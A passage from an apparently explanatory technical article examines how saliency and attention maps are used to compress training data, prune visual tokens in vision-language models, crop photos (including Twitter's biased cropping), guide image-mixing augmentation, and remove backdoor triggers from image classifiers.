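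The MobileNet-V2 also learned slightly more from InfoUtil's data when the ResNet-18 chose the crops (37.1 per cent) than when the MobileNet-V2 chose its own (35.5 per cent). Carter and colleagues found that 5 per cent of an image's pixels could preserve one network's answer but be nearly useless to another. Large, intact crops seem to transfer much better, probably because they usually contain a recognizable object. But the network that chooses the crops also influences the soft labels, so these results can't show how well the map alone transfers.

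Zhong and colleagues come closer to separating the two by using a ResNet-18's labels throughout. At 50 images per class, a ResNet-18 trained on RDED's data reached 58.9 per cent accuracy, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, reached 61.4 per cent. Crops can therefore be useful for training a very different network, although RDED chooses them by loss and not with a saliency map.

### Spending bits where the model is sensitive

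A codec, the software that compresses an image into a file, doesn't have to keep or discard whole regions. It can store important regions precisely and the rest coarsely. For small coding errors, the plain gradient provides the right weights. If the gradient of the output at pixel $i$ is $g_i$ and the coding errors are independent with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and an average of zero, the expected squared change in the output is approximately

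$$\sum_i g_i^2\, \sigma_i^2$$

This is one of the few uses for which local sensitivity is exactly what we need to know. Each extra bit per pixel value typically divides the variance of the error by four. For a fixed total number of bits, the best allocation is then

$$b_i = \bar b + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{g_i^2}{G}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average number of bits per value and $G$ is the geometric mean of the $g_i^2$.

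Suppose the squared gradient $g_i^2$ is 16 in a quarter of the image and 1 elsewhere. Compared with an ordinary codec that uses 3 bits for every value, a codec that uses about 3.9 bits in the sensitive quarter and 1.9 bits elsewhere has the same expected effect on the output and makes the file 21 per cent smaller. The saving depends on guessing the task correctly, because if someone later needs the image for a task that relies on one of the other regions, the squared error there is 4.75 times what the ordinary codec would have left. At heavy compression the errors are no longer small, so the gradient may be a poor guide even for the original task.

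*Dataset Color Quantization* (2026) applies a similar idea to training data. It reduces the number of colours in the images and uses Grad-CAM++ maps to decide which pixels' colours to preserve. A palette of 32 colours needs 5 bits per pixel, compared with 24 in an ordinary colour image, which saves almost 80 per cent before counting the palette. At 5 bits per pixel on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 93.5 per cent accuracy when the map selected 30 per cent of the pixels, 94.4 per cent when it selected half and 93.1 per cent when it selected 80 per cent. Selecting half also worked best at every smaller number of bits. These results show that the share of pixels selected affects accuracy, but testing whether the map's choice of pixels also matters would require a comparison with a random half.

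Bao and colleagues manage without a map. They store each synthetic image as compact codes with a tiny decoder, and adjust both to minimize the number of bits plus a penalty for how badly the data serve for training:

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\; r(\mathcal{S}) + \lambda\,\ell(\mathcal{D}; \mathcal{S})$$

Here $r$ is the size of the compressed dataset $\mathcal{S}$ in bits, $\ell$ is the penalty, $\mathcal{D}$ is the original dataset, and $\lambda$ sets how many bits a gain in accuracy justifies. The method uses bits wherever they improve training, including on background. Bao and colleagues report up to 170 times more compression than standard distillation at similar accuracy. This saving comes from optimizing the whole dataset for one purpose, so it doesn't show how much a saliency map could save. The compressed data may again be poor for a task that the penalty didn't include.

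### Keeping a teacher's shortcut

Letting a trained model choose the training data for its successors could also reinforce the shortcuts it has learned. Suppose 90 of a class's 100 husky photographs show snow, and the teacher has learned to recognize huskies by the snow. The other ten photographs could teach a new model not to rely on snow, but RDED would tend to drop them because the teacher's loss on them is high. Cropping the remaining photographs with a faithful saliency map would then keep the snow. Snow could end up in every husky image instead of 90 per cent of them, and anyone inspecting the compressed data would find no huskies without it.

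InfoUtil might keep some of the ten exceptions because it favors large gradients. But the teacher would then give them soft labels based on the missing snow, so the new model could still learn to rely on snow. Random cropping doesn't fix this either if the same teacher writes the labels.

The main experiments on RDED, FocusDD, InfoUtil and *Dataset Quantization* don't measure this risk, because they mostly test accuracy on ordinary images, where a shortcut usually still works. Zhou and colleagues also test on corrupted images, but accuracy on blurred or noisy images doesn't show whether a model relies on snow. To measure the risk, researchers could plant a known shortcut in part of the training data, compress the data with a teacher that uses the shortcut, and test whether the new model uses it too, as Adebayo and colleagues did in their tests for shortcuts. Repeating the experiment with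 random crops, and with ordinary labels in place of the teacher's, would show whether the harm comes from the selection or the labels.

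## How well does saliency choose which image tokens to drop?

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images. A program that drops image tokens while the model is answering has only milliseconds to choose which to keep, whereas a program that compresses training data can take hours. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that is still the usual test case, divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches and passes one image token per patch to its language model. The question may add only a dozen tokens. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model, can produce thousands of image tokens for a high-resolution image.

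The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so dropping visual tokens saves a lot of it. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that keeping an average of 64 visual tokens per layer instead of 576 in LLaVA-1.5 cut arithmetic operations by 72 per cent and the time per answer by 26 per cent.

### Attention as an importance score

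*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) introduced FastV, the method that most later work uses for comparison. FastV lets all the visual tokens through the first few layers of the language model. It then ranks them by attention and discards the lowest-ranked ones for all the remaining layers. In Wu and colleagues' version, the score of visual token $i$ is the attention it receives from the last text token, averaged over the layer's $H$ sets of attention weights:

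$$s_i = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^{(h)}_{\text{last},\, i}$$

The last text token is a sensible choice because the model uses it to predict the first word of its answer. Getting the attention weights takes almost no extra computation because the model computes them anyway, although the fastest attention software doesn't make them available.

Attention and the gradient are different signals, though engineers use both to decide what matters. A token with a high attention weight may still have little effect on the output. FastV typically ranks the tokens at the second or third of LLaVA-1.5's 32 layers, so its scores can't reflect which tokens the later layers will use.

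Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ZOO-Prune*, estimate something closer to a gradient without a backward pass. They nudge each token $x_i$ in random directions $u_j$ and measure how much the output of the projector changes. The projector $M$ is a small network that converts the image vectors into the language model's format:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left\lVert \frac{M(x_i + h u_j) - M(x_i - h u_j)}{2h} \right\rVert$$

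Kim and colleagues use 64 directions and a step $h$ of 0.01. The calculation doesn't use the language model, so the score can't depend on the question or the answer. If the projector were linear, with $M(x) = Wx$, every term would equal $\lVert W u_j \rVert$ and all the tokens would get the same score. The ranking therefore comes entirely from the projector's non-linearity, which has no obvious connection with whether a token matters to the answer. They justify the shortcut by comparing it with a ranking measured through the vision encoder, the network that produces the image vectors. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.49 on two datasets, and the encoder doesn't process the question either.

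They tested sensitivity on LLaVA-NeXT, which uses up to 2,880 visual tokens, by keeping 320. Choosing tokens by sensitivity alone preserved 92.9 per cent of the model's average score. Choosing tokens as different from one another as possible, with no importance score, preserved 95.1 per cent. Multiplying the two criteria preserved 97.1 per cent, so sensitivity seems to add something to diversity. Repeating the test with random scores in place of the sensitivities would show how much of the 2-point gain depends on sensitivity.

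### Where random selection catches up

Wu and colleagues compared several pruning methods with random selection at different layers of the language model. When they dropped 90 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, none of the methods did better than random selection from about layer 16 onwards. On Qwen2.5-VL, which has 28 layers, random selection matched the pruning methods from layer 21 on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, and from layer 24 on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs.

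To find out why, they measured how much each token helps when it is the only visual token left. For token $k$ at layer $\ell$, its information is

$$I_\ell(k) = P(y \mid \text{only token } k \text{ kept}) - P(y \mid \text{no visual tokens kept})$$

where $y$ is the first token of the correct answer and the model drops the other visual tokens from layer $\ell$ onwards. They also tried removing one token from the full set, but this often changed the output very little because other tokens carried the same information. Their measure avoids that problem, but it misses tokens that help only in combination.

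In the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5, the amount of information varied widely between visual tokens. In a picture of a baseball player, for example, it was higher for tokens on the player than for tokens on the grass. The differences then shrank, and the average fell to almost zero at layer 16 for MME and layer 24 for TextVQA. At that point, Wu and colleagues could delete every visual token with little or no loss, presumably because the text tokens already contained the relevant visual information. Random selection does as well as any ranking in these layers because all the visual tokens have almost no information left. The result therefore doesn't show that attention ranks tokens badly in the layers where they still matter.

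The early layers are a better test. Between layers 1 and 7, most methods kept more information than random selection on 200 MME questions. DivPrune and DART, which choose tokens that differ from one another, did better in those layers than FastV and two other attention-based methods.

Removing the right tokens can improve a model's answers. When Wu and colleagues dropped the 75 per cent of image tokens with the least information at layer 10, LLaVA-1.5's score rose by 27.8 per cent on MME and 6.1 per cent on TextVQA. They think the discarded tokens had been drawing attention away from the useful ones. But their measure of information uses the correct answer, so these gains are an upper bound for a selector that doesn't have that answer.

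Using the correct answer to choose tokens could produce a gain even if the tokens contained no evidence. MME's questions have yes-or-no answers. Suppose each of the 576 tokens pushes the model towards yes or no by a random amount, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and these amounts add up. Their total would typically be about $\sqrt{576} = 24$ in one direction or the other. The 144 tokens that push hardest towards the correct answer would average about 1.27 each, or 183 in total, so keeping only those would make the model right almost every time. Some of the observed gain may come from this effect, and some from removing distractions.

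Wu and colleagues recommend ranking tokens in the early layers and dropping them at random in the deep ones. With an average of 64 tokens per layer, DivPrune preserved 92.4 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's performance on its own and 94.9 per cent with this change. The improvement probably comes from keeping more tokens in the earlier layers. Dropping nearly all the tokens at layer 20 made it possible to keep 17 per cent of them until then, instead of 11 per cent, within the same average.

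### Position, padding and harmless changes

Attention rankings also favour some tokens for reasons unrelated to their content. Language models tend to give more attention to tokens that come later in a sequence, and image tokens usually run from the top left to the bottom right. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, describe the trend with a curve:

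$$f(x) = \mu\, e^{\sigma x}$$

Here $x$ runs from 0 for the first visual token to 1 for the last. With FastV on a set of general questions about photographs, $\sigma$ was 0.91 for the attention scores and 2.56 for how often each token was kept. In the fitted curves, the last token gets about 2.5 times as much attention as the first but is about 13 times as likely to be kept. Pruning exaggerates the bias because a slightly higher score is often enough to put a token above the cut-off.

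Padding causes a similar problem. LLaVA-1.5 adds blank borders to make a photograph square, and the tokens for these borders can receive a lot of attention although they show nothing. Zhao and colleagues divide each score by the fitted curve and set the scores of padding tokens to 0. With both changes, FastV's average over ten benchmarks rose from 59.6 to 62.5 when it kept 128 tokens, close to the unpruned model's 63.1. Its score on POPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture, rose from 72.0 to 83.1.

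On the three benchmarks with separate results for each correction, excluding padding raised FastV's average by 2.2 points, correcting for position raised it by 2.0, and doing both raised it by 2.6. Much of the improvement is therefore possible without a better measure of importance, since padding tokens can be identified automatically. For a fair comparison, a random control should exclude padding too.

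Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) found in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* that changing the padding colour, adding mild noise or rescaling the image can shift image token rankings. They studied attention inside the vision encoder, which other pruning methods use, not the attention FastV uses. On GQA, a set of questions about objects and how they relate, changes of this kind barely changed the unpruned model's accuracy (62.0 to 62.3 per cent, compared with 61.9 on the original images).

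The scores shifted most in uninformative areas. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing those with unstable scores did less harm than removing those with stable scores. At a budget of 64 tokens, about 70 per cent of the original top 64 stayed in the top 64 after the changes, whereas two random sets of 64 would share about 11 per cent.

Song and colleagues therefore give less weight to unstable scores. With 64 tokens kept, this added 0.4 points on GQA and 0.3 on TextVQA, but it required encoding four altered copies of every image. On LLaVA-NeXT, their full method took 233 milliseconds per answer, compared with about 110 for two other pruning methods and 323 without pruning. The faster methods could keep more tokens in the same time.

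### Important tokens can make a poor selection

Song and colleagues also tested whether high attention marks tokens that the model needs. Combining two of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5 gives these accuracies on GQA:

| Visual tokens kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 61.9% |
| 64 with the lowest attention | 38.7% |
| 64 at random | 55.2% |
| 64 with the highest attention | 55.6% |
| 64 chosen for diversity and relevance to the question | 58.7% |

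Removing the tokens with the most attention hurts performance far more than removing random ones, so attention does find tokens that matter. But keeping the 64 highest-scoring tokens is only 0.4 points better than keeping 64 at random, and differences between the two experiments could explain that gap. The highest-scoring tokens often lie close together and repeat the same information, while a random set covers the whole image. Hooker and colleagues found the same pattern when they used SmoothGrad-Squared to rank the pixels of ImageNet photographs.

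When attention and diversity each chose 64 tokens on GQA, the two sets shared only about 20. Song and colleagues then compared versions of their method that used just one of the two criteria. Only diversity led to the right answer on 8.1 per cent of the questions, and only attention did on 5.3 per cent. With 12,578 questions, diversity's 2.8-point advantage is too large to be due to chance, but each criterion also kept evidence that the other discarded.

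Attention may help partly because it finds objects. In *LearnPruner*, Takezoe, Li and colleagues (2026) used a separate program to outline the foreground of each image, then picked foreground tokens at random. Averaged over five benchmarks, this worked about as well as using the vision encoder's attention to choose tokens from the whole image. Using attention to choose among the foreground tokens worked better than either method, so the attention scores contain information beyond the objects' location.

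Attention inside the language model was most useful in the middle layers. Takezoe and colleagues ranked tokens using different layers and used each ranking to drop 90 per cent of the tokens at layer 2. Attention from the text preserved over 95 per cent of the original performance when it came from layer 8 or later middle layers, but less when it came from the first or deepest layers. FastV ranks tokens before attention becomes reliable, but ranking them later means processing all the tokens through more layers. LearnPruner trains a small network to discard most of the tokens before they enter the language model, and uses attention from the text only in a middle layer.

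Choosing tokens is harder when a question involves several images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RI-Prune*, measured how the logit of the correct answer changes when only one visual token is present, and when only that token is missing. They added up these effects for the tokens each method kept. With 4.6 per cent of the tokens left, FastV and VisionZip (which uses the vision encoder's attention) did only slightly better than random selection.

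Attention looks somewhat better when judged by accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL. Averaged over four benchmarks, random selection scored 40.1 per cent, FastV 44.9, VisionZip 46.8 and the unpruned model 63.1. Adding up the effects of single tokens may underestimate how useful a set is, because it ignores how the tokens work together. Lee and colleagues' own method reached 50.7 per cent. It combines relevance to the question with similarities between and within images, and keeps the same number of tokens from each image. Its accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent when it used one ranking across all the images.

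Choosing a diverse set of tokens doesn't always work better than choosing tokens by attention. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, the attention-based method VisionZip averaged 57.4 per cent with 4.6 per cent of the tokens left, while the diversity-based method DivPrune averaged 53.5 per cent.

### Tokens that a robot needs later

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *SAFE-Pruner* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers of one of these models spread their attention widely, while later layers concentrate on the gripper and the objects it has to handle. A program that ranks tokens by early attention can therefore drop ones that later layers would have focused on. This became much more likely when the program dropped over 70 per cent of the tokens.

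Their remedy is to run the model without pruning on occasional frames and record which tokens receive attention in the later layers. For the frames that follow, the program matches each new token to the most similar one in the recorded frame and adds the recorded token's later-layer attention to the new token's score. When the attention pattern changes, for example because the robot has finished picking something up and starts to put it down, the program runs another frame without pruning.

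They tested this on a real two-armed robot, with 200 trials of each of three tasks:

| | Pick and place | Throw a small ball | Pack a doll in a box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 94% | 77% | 73% | 81.3% |
| FastV | 82% | 69% | 56% | 69.0% |
| Forecast of later attention | 90% | 81% | 67% | 79.3% |

FastV's 12-point loss is much larger than chance would explain, but the 2-point gap between the forecasting method and the unpruned model could easily be due to chance.

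The same study contains some of the strongest evidence for attention. In a simulator, a different robot model succeeded in 74.8 per cent of trials without pruning, 74.1 per cent with FastV, and only 20.9 per cent with random pruning, even though random pruning used more computation than FastV. A robot needs the exact position of one small object, which may occupy just a few tokens, so random selection can easily drop them. Attention is far better than random selection for some tasks, although the two were almost equal on GQA.

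### How much accuracy survives, and on which tasks

When a program drops half the tokens, general questions suffer very little but some reading tasks suffer a lot. Wu and colleagues report these scores for Qwen2.5-VL with two diversity-based methods:

| Half the tokens kept | No pruning | DivPrune | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 79.8 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| TextVQA (writing in photographs) | 85.4 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
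| DocVQA (documents) | 94.9 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 88.5 | 84.1 | 75.5 |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 82.3 | 73.9 | 64.4 |

DivPrune preserves 96.7 per cent of the average score but loses over 8 points on infographics. An infographic can have a different fact in each part of the image, so most of its tokens may be needed for one question or another.

Song and colleagues tested larger cuts on the same model, starting from 1,296 tokens, and compared FastV with DivPrune:

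| Tokens kept | TextVQA, FastV | TextVQA, DivPrune | MMBench, FastV | MMBench, DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,296 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| 512 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 81.6 |
| 256 | 81.5 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| 128 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 72.9 | 77.8 |

For reading text, ranking tokens by attention (FastV) is clearly better than choosing a diverse set (DivPrune) at every token budget. Answering a question about one sign requires the tokens on that sign, and only FastV's ranking can depend on the question. For general questions, diversity is better once only a tenth of the tokens remain. At that budget, even the better method loses 11 points on TextVQA, compared with 5 on MMBench.

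Averages over many benchmarks can make pruning look safer than it is, because some questions hardly require the image. Wu and colleagues report results for VTW, a method that deletes every visual token at a fixed layer. To average 64 visual tokens per layer on LLaVA-1.5, VTW has to delete them after about the first four layers. The model's score then fell from 69.5 to 65.2 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 85.9 to 25.2 on POPE.

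Researchers also count token budgets differently, which explains some of FastV's poor reputation. FastV keeps all 576 tokens until it prunes, so when Wu and colleagues allow it an average of 64 per layer, it can keep only about 12 after the third layer. It scored 46.0 on TextVQA under that budget. When Zhao and colleagues let it keep 64 tokens after layer 2, it scored 55.1, about the same as DivPrune at 64 tokens.

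Using fewer tokens does not always save time. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-VL, DivPrune kept 23.5 per cent of the tokens and cut the arithmetic from 57.8 to 10.8 trillion operations, but the average time per answer rose from 8.1 to 8.8 seconds, apparently because of the time spent choosing tokens. RI-Prune took 5.6 seconds with the same share of tokens. The fairest comparison would give every method the same total time and include a version that shrinks the image before encoding it. In models such as Qwen2.5-VL, where the number of tokens depends on the resolution, halving an image's width and height reduces the tokens to about a quarter without having to rank them.

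## What goes wrong when a map decides how an input is edited?

Some programs use a saliency map to drop image tokens, which leaves the picture itself intact. Others use the map to crop the picture, paste part of it into another image or paint over a region. The person or model that receives the result then works from the edited version.

### Twitter's automatic crop

In 2018, Twitter began using a saliency model to crop photographs in users' timelines. The model scored a grid of points in each photograph, and a program then trimmed the width or height to keep the highest-scoring point in view.

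Here, "saliency" means where the model predicts people will look, not what a classifier relied on. Twitter's engineers had trained the model on eye-tracking data. Twitter's experience shows what can happen when a program turns scores into a decision, but it isn't evidence about whether Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients is faithful.

In September 2020, users complained that Twitter's image cropping favoured white people over Black people. Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far, which used 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, had shown no racial or gender bias. But 200 comparisons leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so a test of this size would usually miss a gap of 4 points.

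Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a much larger test at Twitter. They joined Wikidata photographs of two celebrities from different groups side by side and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups, for a margin of error of about 1 percentage point. An unbiased crop would choose each group half the time. The first four results below add 50 per cent to the gaps reported in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), and the last is from the full study.

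| Comparison | How often the crop chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and compared the highest scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. The result therefore depended partly on what else was in the picture. Yee and colleagues tentatively suggest that lighter skin stands out more against the dark backgrounds of most of these photographs.

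Cropping around the single highest-scoring point makes small differences in score matter more, an effect Yee and colleagues call argmax bias. If the difference between two people's scores varies roughly like a normal distribution, the higher-scoring group is chosen 58 per cent of the time when its average lead is only a fifth of a standard deviation. Within one photograph, a face that scores 0.51 always beats one that scores 0.49, and everyone who posts that photograph gets the same crop.

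They also consider choosing the point at random in proportion to the scores, which would give the second face a 49 per cent chance but make the crop unpredictable. Another option they consider is to centre the crop on the average position of the high-scoring points, but with one person at each edge, the crop might show the empty space between them.

Users had also complained that the program cropped photographs of women to their bodies. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, and found at most three in each group where the crop missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, used 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, with company logos behind them. Twitter's program cropped 138 of these (41 per cent) to the body, often because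 the highest-scoring point was on a logo, so a crop could show a woman's body even if the model hadn't learned to look at women's bodies.

Prabhu and colleagues also compared faces from a standard research collection, placing one above the other with a white gap between them. Twitter's program chose the white woman over the Black woman in 409 of 500 pairs, or 82 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in the company's test. Apple's model chose the Black woman in 396 of the 500. In an informal test by a Twitter user, with 92 pairs from the same collection, Twitter's crop had favoured Black people. Prabhu and colleagues found that small changes to the shape, lighting or background could radically change the results, so these percentages depend on the test images as well as the model.

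Twitter concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people". In May 2021, it began showing photographs with standard aspect ratios in full to all users and let them preview images before posting. Equal win rates alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because a program could treat two groups equally on average and still crop out the person a photograph was about.

### Mixing training images

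Engineers often add altered copies of images to a training set, a practice called augmentation. A popular method, CutMix, pastes a random rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. If a piece of a cat photograph covers 20 per cent of a dog photograph, the new label is 80 per cent dog and 20 per cent cat, even if the piece shows only the sofa and none of the cat.

Three methods use saliency to avoid this. *SaliencyMix* (Uddin, Monira and colleagues, 2020) cuts the rectangle around the most salient pixel, again using a model of human vision rather than the classifier. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) uses the gradient of the network being trained. It moves the high-scoring regions of both images so that as many as possible remain visible in the mixture, and smooths the result because the scores are noisy. *KeepAugment* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) leaves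 the salient region unaltered while distorting or erasing other parts of the image.

SaliencyMix's largest gains over CutMix came when Uddin and colleagues trained without ordinary augmentation. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18's error was then 34.4 per cent with CutMix and 28.7 per cent with SaliencyMix. With ordinary augmentation, which most engineers use, the errors were 19.4 and 19.3 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

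Qin, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *ResizeMix*, tested directly whether the choice of region matters. They used Grad-CAM to choose which part of a CIFAR-100 image to cut out, then pasted it at a random position in another image:

| Part cut out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most salient | 84.07% |
| Least salient | 83.93% |
| Random | 84.14% |
| Whole image, shrunk | 84.31% |

The map made almost no difference. CIFAR-100 images are tiny and their objects often fill the frame, so even the least salient part may contain some of the object. ImageNet should therefore give saliency a better chance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenMixup*, trained several networks on it, giving every method the same number of passes through the data:

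| Accuracy in per cent | CutMix | SaliencyMix | Puzzle Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 77.17 | 77.14 | 77.54 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 77.62 | 77.93 | 78.02 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.73 | 72.07 | 72.85 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 80.13 | 79.88 | 77.37 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.23 | 81.37 | 79.60 |

SaliencyMix beat CutMix in two of the five tests. Puzzle Mix was slightly better on the convolutional networks and clearly worse on the transformers.

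Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a re-test, *OA-CutMix*, in which they trained two transformers and two ResNets on three datasets. They also tested Attentive CutMix, which uses a pretrained network to choose the patches, and a version of CutMix that leaves the mixed image alone but corrects its label to match how much of each object is visible.

| | Transformers, average accuracy | ResNets, average accuracy | Time to mix 128 images |
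|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 74.0% | 75.3% | 0.6–0.7 ms |
| Attentive CutMix | 73.6% | 76.2% | 56 ms |
| Puzzle Mix | 72.9% | 76.2% | 273–301 ms |
| CutMix with corrected labels | 75.9% | 76.3% | 1.0 ms |

Using saliency raised scores by about 1 point on the ResNets and lowered them by up to 1 point on the transformers. Neither study let CutMix use the extra computing time for more training, so the maps would probably look worse if both methods had the same computing time. Qin and colleagues estimate that SaliencyMix adds 280 GPU hours to one ImageNet training run, where it scored 0.14 points higher than CutMix.

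Nauen and colleagues argue that saliency helps mainly because the label then matches the picture better. They found that in 17 per cent of CutMix images, the label includes a class whose object isn't visible at all. But their control experiment suggests that the better match isn't the whole explanation. When they corrected the labels using object outlines from images of other classes, about 60 per cent of the gain over CutMix on Tiny ImageNet remained. Even a mismatched outline reflects that objects tend to be near the centre, and it makes the labels more varied.

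In the same study, Puzzle Mix had its best results when the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained transformer to recognize bird species. The transformer reached 84.1 per cent accuracy with Puzzle Mix, compared with 79.7 with CutMix and 82.5 with Mixup, which blends two whole images. RDED's crops also helped most with similar-looking classes, in that case dog breeds.

Always using the peak of the map has the same drawback here as in dataset distillation. *Saliency Grafting* (2021) argues that this practice deprives the network of difficult but useful examples, and samples regions from the map instead. New methods still report gains. *TdAttenMix* (2025), which also uses attention to guide mixing, beats SaliencyMix by 2.5 to 4.25 points on small datasets, but SaliencyMix is another saliency method, so this comparison doesn't show whether TdAttenMix beats mixing random regions.

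*KeepOriginalAugment* (2024) points out that the region KeepAugment protects no longer matches its altered surroundings. A network could learn to rely on the undistorted rectangle, which ordinary photographs don't contain. *IPF-RDA* (2025) objects that gradient maps change too little when an adversarial alteration changes the predicted class. But its proof gives only an upper limit on that change, and other researchers have shown that maps can change drastically between nearly identical images.

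### Removing triggers and shortcuts

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model. For example, the model might classify any image with a certain small sticker as a particular person. The sticker, called the trigger, is then the main reason for the prediction, so a faithful map should highlight it.

*Februus* (2019) cleans images before classification. It computes a Grad-CAM map, covers the most influential region with a neutral colour, and then fills that region in using a generative network trained to make the result look natural. Without the filling step, masking can lower the classifier's performance by up to 10 per cent, because on a clean image the map highlights the object itself.

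Errors that masking causes on clean images matter because most images are clean. If one image in 1,000 contains a trigger, and masking removes every trigger but causes errors on 10 per cent of clean images, the defence causes about 100 new errors for every attack it stops. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) therefore uses Grad-CAM only to narrow the search, then looks for the trigger itself within the highlighted area, which is safer than erasing whatever the map ranks highest.

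Triggers are harder to remove when an image contains several. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps can then spread over several places. The paper's method, TRIM, removes objects or regions one at a time until it finds a trigger. In practice it makes one cleaning pass per image, so it removes only the first trigger it detects. In the paper's examples, the map returned to the traffic sign or the fish after cleaning. This suggests that cleaning worked, but a plausible map doesn't prove that the backdoor is inactive. If either of two triggers is enough to activate it, the model behaves like $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, and removing one trigger doesn't change the output. The direct test is whether the model now gives the right class.

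An accidental shortcut can be harder to remove than a sticker because it may be spread across the whole image. Covering one region leaves most of a blur, a colour shift or a particular scanner's noise in place. Even if the shortcut is a visible hospital tag, the model may still be able to identify the hospital from the image's contrast after the tag is covered.

The mask can also become a new shortcut, as it can in ROAR. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cancer scans have a timestamp, but only 100 of 1,000 healthy scans do. A model that predicts cancer whenever it detects a timestamp is right 90 per cent of the time. If an engineer covers every timestamp with a grey box and retrains the model, it can predict cancer from the box with the same accuracy. Covering the same corner of every scan would remove this signal, but it would also hide any anatomy there.

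Someone who knows how a map will be used can design an input that produces a misleading map, and all these defences also have to allow for that.

### Errors that the edit hides

A doctor who sees a heatmap over a complete scan can disagree with it, but if a program has already painted over the highlighted region, the doctor may not know that anything is missing. More realistic inpainting makes this worse, because a convincing patch of healthy tissue looks like evidence that the patient is well. Computing another map from the edited scan doesn't help, because it can't highlight what has been removed.

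The three uses differ in how easily someone can undo a mistake. Twitter could stop cropping and show the photographs in full. Augmentation usually makes temporary copies, and engineers can measure the harm by training a model without augmentation. But if a hospital replaces its original scans with cleaned ones, a wrong edit is permanent and affects every model trained on those scans.

Anyone who edits images this way should keep the originals, store the mask with each edited copy, and tell the next user which region changed. The program can also classify both versions and send them to a person if the answers differ. The edit may have removed a trigger or the object itself, and the person needs both versions to tell which. Even if the answers match, the edit may have removed something that the model ignores but a doctor needs.
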